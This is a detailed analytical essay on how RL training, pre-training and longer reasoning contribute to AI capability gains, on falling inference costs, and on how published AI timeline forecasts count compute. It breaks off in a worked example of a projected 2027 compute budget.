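In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match its reasoning successor. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. On this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1-high on GPQA Diamond. For the step from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their central estimate was about ten times, with a range of 1 to 100 times.

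Ho and Berg think the reasoning training most likely added less than 20 per cent to the original model's compute. If it brought the same gain as the compute of eight extra pre-training runs, each RL FLOP was worth at least 40 pre-training FLOP. But that figure includes the benefit of longer answers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with "extended thinking" on or off, so Ho and Berg attributed the gain with thinking off to training and the rest to longer thinking. Each contributed about half on a logarithmic scale. If the same split held for o1, training alone would account for a factor of three, and each RL FLOP would be worth at least 10 pre-training FLOP. Even this may overstate the effect of training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

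Another bias works in the opposite direction. Newer GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, but Ho and Berg's curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. The curve therefore rises too steeply and understates how much extra pre-training a high score would need.

The gain also varies by task. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 thinking tokens, its gain in equivalent pre-training compute was four times as large on a practice version of AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, and it barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photo was taken.

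### Comparing answers of equal length

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used the same Claude data to correct for answer length. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through them. He then compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the line's value at the same number of tokens. The difference is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from answers up to 30 times longer.

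| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The straight line probably exaggerates the result for AIME, because scores can't fall below zero and the true curve must flatten near zero. Ord finds that longer answers still account for most of the gain when he uses an S-curve instead.

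These shares show how much of the gain requires extra compute at every use, but not how much of it RL caused. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not use answers 30 times longer, allowing them would have barely improved its MATH score. Adding RL afterwards would then have brought nearly all of the 34 points. Ord's calculation credits RL with only 6 points because it adds RL first and length second.

Ord says that RL taught the model to use longer reasoning. Jean-Stanislas Denain, replying to him in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that this is largely how RL helps. But he adds that RL also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute.

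### From two charts to a factor of a million

To estimate the gains from more RL, Ord used two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. One shows the model's AIME score rising with RL compute, the other with test-time compute. In both, compute increases about 100-fold along a logarithmic axis. The increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. Since the RL line is about half as steep, Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

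He checked this against OpenAI's training curve for o3, which covers a wider range. On that curve, 10,000 times more RL raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26 to 88 per cent. These slopes are the basis for his rule that ten times more RL raises scores about as much as three times more tokens per answer.

Pre-training compute grew about 100-fold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Ord equates that increase with using 1,000 times more compute for inference or 1,000,000 times more for RL.

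Small errors in the slopes change these estimates a lot. If a rise from 33 to 66 per cent takes exactly 100 times more RL, a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 4,300 times more. The o3 curve implies about 7,400 times more. The equivalent of a GPT generation would then take about 280,000 or 640,000 times more RL, respectively, rather than 1,000,000. Jones's board-game rate would lower the estimate further. All of these increases are still far more than a developer could afford, so Ord's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

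Denain objects that the charts contain few data points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. The missing numbers matter less for the slope than he suggests, because a later version of the chart shows relative compute and confirms the 100-fold range. But without absolute amounts, outsiders can't tell how much compute the model used to reach a given score, or compare it directly with another company's RL run.

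Ord's comparisons between models are weaker evidence for his rule. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but Ord infers that increase from the rule, so this comparison can't confirm the rule. Better methods or a different base model could explain part of either improvement. Ho and Berg think it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

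The slope may also have become steeper since o3. Denain notes that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, scores rose more than twice as steeply with their improved recipe as with GRPO, though the experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did. He also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost. Better and more varied environments have probably also made the slope steeper since then.

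If the slope doubled, RL would be as effective as inference, and matching a GPT generation would take 1,000 times more RL instead of 1,000,000. But a steeper S-curve reaches its ceiling sooner, so a developer might not be able to sustain that slope across a 1,000-fold increase.

### When ten times more RL stops being cheap

Under Ord's rule, each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain but requires more additional compute than the last. The table applies his calculation of the compute required to four starting points, with pre-training compute set at 1.

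| RL before the increase | Total training compute before | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute by about 1,000,000 times while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another increase of that size would make training about 1,000,000 times as expensive. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, it would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each and using five years' worth of the world's electricity production.

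He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Grok 4 appeared to have reached that point, based on xAI's chart. Reflection has gone further with Beam, whose RL took 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. At that ratio, using ten times as much RL would multiply the total by about 7.

A developer can get the same gain from ten times more RL or from answers three times as long, and which takes less compute depends on how much it uses to serve customers. If it uses 100 units of compute for pre-training, 10 for RL and 200 for serving over the model's lifetime, ten times more RL adds 90 units, while tripling the length of every answer adds 400. Once RL has reached 100 units, increasing it tenfold adds 900, so longer answers take less compute. The two options add the same amount when RL is at about 44 units. That point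 would be higher for a developer with more customers, because longer answers would add more compute.

A developer's total R&D compute would grow by less than the table suggests, because final training runs are a minority of it. If the final run takes 10 per cent of R&D compute, making it 5.5 times larger raises the total by 45 per cent, provided that experiments stay the same size. The next tenfold increase in RL compute would then roughly quadruple the total. Developers therefore have room for about one more tenfold increase in RL compute before further increases require a much larger R&D budget.

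### How fast the cost of longer thinking falls

Denain's other main objection is that longer answers may not stay expensive. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models catch up, models reason more concisely and hardware improves. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI system can first complete it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

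His example uses FrontierMath, a set of maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million for the same score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold over the eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

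Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tested such rates on more models. They calculated each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. That cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90 per cent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on practice AIME (5.3 to 25.9).

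That agrees well with Denain's range, but it depends on which models and abilities a forecaster has in mind. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the cost fell by a factor of 3.8 a year on GPQA Diamond and 7.0 on AIME. It fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest GPQA scores and 1.7 for the lowest. On the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 means the cost could have risen. Denain also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall because distilled models do unusually well on them.

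Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in the price per token. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability, then estimated how list prices changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent), or a factor of 1.7. Other reasonable ways of measuring capability gave falls of 29 to 59 per cent a year. His main index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

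Zhu's index covers all the benchmarked models on sale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates cover only the best-value ones. This explains little of the gap, because the cheapest sufficiently capable models in Zhu's data became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year. Changes in the number of tokens used could explain more. In Denain's FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, while the price per token nearly tripled. A price per token can reflect the saving from using fewer tokens only indirectly, if the model's higher scores raise its measured capability. But Gundlach and colleagues say that recent models often use more tokens, so changes in token use don't always make the total cost fall faster than the price per token.

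Zhu's data don't establish that the cost per completed task fell. They don't rule out a rapid fall either, because he had to use token counts from July or August 2026 for every earlier month. Zhu cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI gave the same rate in September 2026.

The next table shows how long each rate would take to cancel out a 30-fold increase in cost per answer, the largest increase in Ord's Claude comparison.

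| Estimate | Annual fall in cost | Time to cancel out a 30-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token | 1.7 times | 6.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, practice AIME | 11.7 times | 17 months |
| Emberson and Roodman, cost per task | 13 times | 16 months |

Denain's estimate of 5 to 10 times is therefore reasonable for the cheapest way to reach a given score on these science and maths tests. It's much less reliable for programming or for the average price of AI. These rates already include the effect of better algorithms, so a forecaster who adds algorithmic progress separately would count it twice. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall in price to algorithms.

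Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year in the same study. Denain and Ord can both be right about costs, because an ability becomes cheap within a few years after it first appears, while the newest abilities keep getting more expensive. A forecast of when AI can first do a task should use the rising cost, but a forecast of widespread use should also allow for the later fall.

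### Progress at a fixed cost

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores rose when spending per benchmark stayed the same. They measured progress in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year overall and by 0.68 a year at constant cost. On practice AIME, the rates were 2.6 and 2.2. Higher spending thus accounts for about half of the progress on GPQA and a sixth on AIME.

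This can be reconciled with Ord's finding that longer answers mattered most on AIME, because cost depends on the price of each token as well as the number of tokens. If a small, cheap model is trained to reason at length, its AIME score can rise a lot without much extra spending. The regression also supports Ord in that, at any given date, the same proportional increase in spending went with a gain on AIME over two and a half times as large as on GPQA.

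Costs can also rise because models take on longer tasks, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separates from longer thinking. If an agent does a two-hour programming job for $20 and its successor does a 20-hour job for $200, the cost is ten times higher, but so is the cost of hiring a person, and the AI remains equally competitive. Greenblatt counts an increase as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises relative to the human cost. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, although he illustrated the idea with invented data.

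Ord replied with cost curves based on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The curves for several OpenAI models cross, so a newer model can be cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. He also found that a newer model could cost more per hour of human work than an older one, even when each was at the most economical point on its curve. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show the performance of agents that are stopped early. An agent that plans for a small budget might do better, so the curves probably overstate the cost of short tasks. Ord accepted that they don't show the best performance possible at each cost.

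### Testing the slopes on newer models

Testing Ord's slopes would require scores from several stages of one RL run, the compute used by each stage and the length of the answers. The published total of RL GPU-hours for Beam, released in 2026, isn't enough to calculate a slope.

Denain's FrontierMath comparison is a rough check. By Ord's rule, using 8.6 times fewer tokens for the same score would take about 74 times more RL. RL alone probably didn't produce this saving in eight months. GPT-5.2's tokens cost almost three times as much as o4-mini's, so it may be a larger model, and OpenAI has probably also improved its methods. The comparison therefore can't show whether the slope for RL itself became steeper.

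Results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, don't fit a single slope for test-time compute. Ord found that several OpenAI models' scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, rose at a rate equivalent to going from 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times more inference. But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored higher at its maximum reasoning setting than at its medium one, and the total cost was lower. Forecasts that apply a slope from single-answer maths questions to agents need to allow for such savings.

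In February 2026 Ord gave a more detailed forecast in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He thought RL compute could grow tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then tenfold again, because OpenAI had already used about ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5. By his slopes, 100 times more RL compute is equivalent to about 4.6 times more pre-training compute, or a third of a GPT generation. If the RL slope were twice as steep, it would be equivalent to two-thirds of a generation.

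Ord expected a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought compute scaling would continue to help, but perhaps half as much as it had since 2020. He didn't address Denain's points about better RL methods or falling costs in the thread.

In April 2026 Epoch AI reported strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. That doesn't refute a forecast that progress will slow from 2027. Ord also expects the task lengths METR measures to keep growing, partly because developers spend more on inference, so a benchmark that ignores cost might not show much of a slowdown.

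A developer could settle much of the dispute by testing several stages of one RL run with the same limit on answer length. If Ord's slopes are right, ten times as much RL compute should raise a mid-range AIME score by about 15 points, while a slope twice as steep would raise it by about 30. If o1's answers grew longer during RL, as those of DeepSeek's R1 did, even the 15-point gain includes some benefit from longer thinking.

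## What existing forecasts count, and the bottlenecks and dates they reach

Few forecasts of AI timelines separately estimate how fast capability rises with RL, pre-training and longer thinking, the kind of slopes Ord and Denain dispute. Most project one or two compute series and use a single figure for software progress to cover everything else. Comparing them requires knowing which compute each forecaster counts, how they convert it into capability, which bottleneck they expect first and what date they reach.

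### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

Early forecasters counted run-time compute. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations the human brain does per second and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when computers matched that rate. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen in 2010 and later changed the date to 2040, while Kurzweil and Legg predicted the late 2020s.

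Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain. Cotra also forecast improvements in algorithms and expressed them as extra training compute, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as today's counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of "effective compute". The median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

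With this method, the date depends on when a developer can afford the training run, not on what the finished system costs to run. A threshold based on the brain also covers only what the brain computes. Children learn in the real world, so a developer who had to simulate a world to train an AI would need compute beyond the threshold.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) kept a training requirement derived from the brain but added the effect of AI on AI research. Davidson's summary, published by Open Philanthropy, defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute. Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of them and AI that can do them all. The model then simulates how quickly the world crosses that gap as spending on training grows and research improves chips and software.

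In Davidson's model, run-time compute affects the forecast date because AI systems do part of the research. Their contribution depends on the share of tasks they can do and the compute available to run them. Experiments also need compute. Davidson represents all algorithmic progress as a gain in effective compute, so a better RL environment would count as better software, however much compute it took to build or run.

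With Davidson's settings, the model predicted that AGI, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since advanced faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this brings the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, also explicitly divides compute between training and inference. Its median settings give a date of 2034.

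Compute spent on simulated games can distort even a plain count of training compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* leaves two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its trend because most of their compute went into such games. For AlphaGo Zero this was mainly search, so it corresponds more to rollouts than to the environment. With both programs included, the best fit has growth slowing in 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 390-fold at that rate, compared with about 1,300-fold at 4.2 times a year. Including or excluding two old programs can therefore change a five-year projection by a factor of about three.

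### When RL catches up with the largest training runs

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that RL compute, which was growing tenfold every three to five months, would have to grow more slowly once it matched the compute of the largest training runs, which was growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 only four months after o1.

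If RL starts at a share s of a frontier run's compute and grows tenfold every d months, it catches up after

−log₁₀(s) ÷ (1/d − log₁₀(4)/12) months.

The second bracket is the number of factors of ten that RL gains on the total each month. When d is 4, this is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. RL that starts at 1 per cent of the total is two factors of ten behind, so it needs 10 months to catch up.

| RL's starting share | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
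|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 months | 5 months | 6.7 months |
| 1% | 7.1 months | 10 months | 13.4 months |
| 0.1% | 10.6 months | 15 months | 20 months |

At the middle rate, RL matches pre-training, with half of the total each, about six weeks before the times in the table.

The starting share was the hardest part to estimate. Josh You used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the RL behind DeepSeek's R1, compared with more than 10²⁶ for the largest runs. A share of 0.6 per cent gives a crossing in about 11 months, or April 2026, which fits his conclusion that the two would probably meet by 2026. The GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero imply about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which would delay the crossing by six months. Other models were even less informative. Nvidia's RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1 per cent of the compute that went into pre-training its base model, but Nvidia had first trained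 the model on reasoning written by R1.

Some developers reached parity early. If xAI's Grok 4 chart shows FLOP, RL was half of the total in July 2025. Working back at You's middle growth rate, RL's share would have been about a fifth in May, far above the estimate from R1. But growth doesn't have to be smooth, because a company can assign half of a cluster to RL as soon as it has the tasks and software to use it. Reflection's Beam also passed parity in GPU-hours, but its RL used only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of You's frontier figure. Analysts put RL's share for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under 5 per cent. The projected timing was therefore about right for the fastest developers, but no single date applies to the whole industry.

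Josh You also thought progress in reasoning models might slow after the crossing. That has been less evident so far, since Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on most of its measures. He had allowed for this, because better data and algorithms might explain most of the earlier gains. He also named two limits that could stop RL from scaling before chip supply does: a shortage of suitable problems, and the cost of the experiments needed to find which problems and reward models work.

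Growth in total training compute could slow too. An analysis by Epoch AI attributes growth of about 4.2 times a year to chips becoming 1.41 times as fast, clusters using 1.69 times as many chips and training runs lasting 1.53 times as long. These factors multiply to less than 4.2 because each comes from a different set of models. If runs kept lengthening at that rate, a 100-day run would become a 358-day run in three years. If developers stopped lengthening them, total compute would grow by only about 2.7 times a year, and if RL compute had caught up with the total, its growth would have to slow too.

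### Time horizons with and without a compute term

METR's time-horizon extrapolation has no explicit compute term. It extends the trend from 2019 to 2025, when the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Starting from two-hour tasks in mid-2025, roughly where the trend then stood, agents would need 6.4 doublings to reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, which they would do in early 2029.

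This forecast sets no limits on inputs, but it still depends on compute because it assumes that whatever mixture of pre-training, RL, experiments and longer thinking produced the past trend will sustain it. AI Futures Project puts the doubling time during the period of rapid RL growth at about four months. At that rate, the same agent reaches one-month tasks in August 2027, 19 months sooner. If the faster rate came mainly from RL catching up with pre-training, forecasters should not extend it for long.

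Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, add compute to the forecast with two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is compute for experiments. A higher β means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and a higher λ means that experiments bring better returns. When experiments grow at a steady rate, growth in A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, then

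growth in time horizon = c × growth in R&D compute,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This works only if the returns to training compute follow a power law, so Whitfill and colleagues tested that on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models that had similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted 30 measurements well, and ten times more training compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains shrank somewhat at the top end. Both families predate large-scale RL for reasoning, so the slope mostly describes pre-training.

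The same slope implies that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.9 to 37. The total effect of compute and algorithms on time horizon is much better established than how much each contributes.

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's R&D compute since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then extended it to 2030 using the company's spending projections. The series includes experiments and training but excludes inference. Growth slows from about 2028, which delays a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for higher targets because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. In a version of the forecast with diminishing returns to training compute, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead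 of two.

These delays depend on ruling out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. In the main model, experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that adds human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown by a factor of 1.6 a year, but not AI systems working as researchers. In that version, halving compute growth cut growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

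The model's result also depends on the assumption that training and experimental compute grow together. If a developer's R&D compute doubles while the share for final training runs rises from 10 to 20 per cent, training compute quadruples and experimental compute grows 1.8 times. With Whitfill and colleagues' values, the time horizon would eventually grow 2.4 times, compared with 1.85 times if the shares had stayed the same. Moving compute from pre-training to RL would not affect the result, because C includes both.

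### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding at a leading developer, a milestone AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The model divides compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running automated coders. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and it determines how many coding tasks AI can do. Automated coding and experiments improve software efficiency, which raises effective compute further. Compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck because, as automation speeds up coding, researchers have more ideas ready to test than they have the chips to test.

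The model counts both RL and pre-training as training compute. It does not model the supply of synthetic data and new environments separately, because it assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, thinks that modelling data explicitly would lengthen timelines slightly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the group's earlier scenario, allocated 20 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2027 to synthetic data.

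The definition of the milestone limits test-time compute by requiring automated coders to use at most 5 per cent of the developer's compute. If the first system able to do all the coding needed 50 per cent, its compute use would have to fall tenfold before it qualified. That would take about 17 months if it fell 5.3-fold a year, the rate at which Gundlach and colleagues found costs falling on GPQA Diamond. A forecaster who ignored the limit would date the milestone about 17 months earlier.

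The model has no separate term for diminishing returns to RL, although Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its developers, thinks they matter. In December 2025 he suspected that RL had caused the faster progress since 2024, and that progress would slow towards its long-run average as RL became most of training compute. He kept his median date at late 2029 but widened the range around it. By April 2026 the median had moved to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to a newer version of METR's data.

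A later update by AI Futures Project estimates the compute needed for an Automated Coder in two further ways, from revenue and from how much AI speeds up engineers. All three methods gave similar dates. The speed-up can also be used to forecast a date without counting compute. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months.

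The forecast depends heavily on the starting value for the speed-up, and the main evidence for that value is weak. Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate. Starting from 1.2 would add a year to the forecast.

The update also simulates the training run that turns better software into a better model, so research gains no longer take effect at once. But the compute projections still date from December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, now expects more investment than they assume. He also mentions a rumoured backlog of pre-training improvements that could speed up progress in 2026. The update calls treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", but its main measure still relies on such a number. All its dates assume that developers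 go as fast as they technically can.

### A simpler model with one compute series

Thomas Kwa built a smaller version with eight parameters instead of 33, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It drops time horizons entirely. Its central equations are

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × log(CS/E₅₀))

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and v sets how quickly automation rises. The constants α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute.

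People do only the tasks that AI can't, so human labour runs short on those tasks. When AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much labour as it would with no automation. But Kwa gives labour much less weight than compute. If labour has a quarter of the total weight, raising automation from 37.5 to 90 per cent speeds up research only as much as having 1.8 times as much compute would.

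At the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5 per cent of AI research in January 2026, and reaching 99 per cent takes about two million times more effective compute. He starts with software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. As a rough calculation, if that rate stayed constant, AI would reach 99 per cent after 5.7 years, in late 2031. Kwa's full simulation also includes slower compute growth after 2029 and faster research through automation. Its median is 2032, though the text gives both the middle and the end of that year.

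The single series C replaces both E and C in Whitfill and colleagues' model, which again requires the assumption that experiments and training grow together. The figure of 2.6 may be low for a leading company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5 times a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If computing per gigawatt also keeps improving at the rate implied by OpenAI's past figures, the company's arithmetic capacity would grow about 3.4 times a year.

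### Ord's slowdown as a date

Ord forecasts slower progress from 2027 but gives no date for any particular capability. He expects the slowdown because further RL is getting more expensive and brings small gains, and because longer answers add to the cost every time the model is used.

We can apply his estimate that scaling might help half as much as before to Whitfill and colleagues' model. If the direct gain from training compute is halved and experiments keep improving algorithms at the old rate, the time horizon grows at 74 per cent of its former pace, so its doubling time rises from seven months to 9.4. If this slowdown begins in January 2027, the time horizon reaches one month at the end of 2029 instead of in March of that year. This nine-month delay is much shorter than the four years Whitfill and colleagues find, because they expect growth in compute itself to slow, which affects experiments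 as well as training.

Kokotajlo agrees with Ord's diagnosis of RL but expects an Automated Coder in 2028. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to AI automating AI research. Kokotajlo thinks that much larger versions of current systems, trained on more varied environments, could plausibly automate almost all of it. Ord's slopes describe the gain from a given increase in compute and don't include feedback from automated research.

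### How much of the difference comes from scope

| Forecast | Compute counted | How it becomes capability | What runs short first | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training | A threshold based on the brain | Affordable training compute | 2050, transformative AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | Training, experiments, running AI researchers | A threshold based on the brain, with automated research | Effective compute for training | 2040, AGI; earlier with newer data |
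| You, Epoch AI, 2025 | RL and total training | Roughly logarithmic returns | Room for RL within training compute | RL catches up by 2026 |
| METR's trend, 2025 | None explicitly | Extrapolation over time | Nothing | 2029, one-month tasks |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Training and experiments | A power law | Growth in R&D compute | 2033, one-month tasks |
| METR, Kwa's model, 2026 | One series for all R&D | Share of research automated | Human labour | 2032, 99% of AI research |
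| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Training, experiments, running AI coders | Share of coding automated | Compute for experiments | Mid-2028, Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) |
| Ord, 2026 | Pre-training, RL, inference | A separate slope for each | Affordable RL compute | Slower progress from 2027 |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts use different milestones. An AI that automates coding could arrive years before one that matches the Industrial Revolution in impact, so two forecasters who agreed about everything else could still give different dates.

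The AI Futures Project has measured more directly than anyone else how the choice of which compute to count changes a forecast. Its AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its newer model, with median settings, predicts one in December 2031. About one of the five years' difference comes from counting compute for experiments, which the older model left out. About two come from a smaller effect of automated research before that point, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from other parameters.

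The shape of a curve can matter far more than which compute a forecast counts. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR, changing it can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's trend and Whitfill and colleagues' forecast would give the same date if R&D compute kept growing at its past rate, so the four years between them don't come from scope either. Updating the growth of compute and algorithms in the same model moved Davidson's date from 2040 to around 2030.

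The choice of which compute to count affects the forecast date indirectly, through the growth rate a forecaster chooses. In the rough version of Kwa's model, replacing 2.6-fold growth with the 4.2-fold growth of training compute brings the date forward by about 11 months. The effect is limited because software supplies more than half of the growth in effective compute.

The choice is harder while RL compute is catching up with pre-training compute. In the earlier example, pre-training compute grew 4.5-fold in a year, while pre-training and RL compute together grew 8.2-fold. If the forecaster uses 8.2 for one year and 4.5 afterwards, the forecast date is about two months earlier than if they use 4.5 throughout. Using 8.2 indefinitely would make it nine months earlier.

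## A worked example: one projected budget counted in four ways

Published forecasts count different compute, but they also differ in their milestones, equations and data. To isolate the effect of which compute is counted, this section adds up one projected budget in four ways. The budget comes from Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The forecast breaks down a leading company's compute by activity.

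Dean uses OpenAI as his example of a leading company. In his budget, training runs cover pre-training and post-training, which is mostly RL. Synthetic data generation includes searching for good answers and filtering out bad ones. Research experiments test new methods, and research automation means running AI systems that work on the company's own research. External deployment serves customers. Monitoring uses a model that needs less compute to check about half of the text the other models read and write.

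He calls his estimates of chip production and of each company's share "uncertain but informed", but the split by activity "a best guess not an informed forecast".

The scenario assumes the company starts no large pre-training run in 2027 and continues post-training the model it trained in 2026. Dean expects training compute to stay roughly constant during the year, partly because moving the model's parameters to more locations would be a security risk. New chips go mainly to AI researchers and their experiments. As AI researchers produce more ideas to test, the share of compute used for experiments rises from 6 per cent in 2026 to 35 per cent in the last quarter of 2027.

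### The four counts

Dean's total for 2026 is 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training runs take 40 per cent of it, or 1.6 × 10²⁸, and pre-training takes 40 per cent of that, or 6.4 × 10²⁷. Synthetic data takes 20 per cent of the total, or 8 × 10²⁷.

For 2027 he gives separate totals and shares for each quarter. The next table shows each quarter's total multiplied by its shares, in units of 10²⁷ FLOP. The last quarter follows the version of the scenario in which the company keeps racing its rivals.

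| Quarter of 2027 | Whole budget | Training runs | Pre-training, included in training runs | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 6.0 (30%) | 0.60 | 5.4 (27%) |
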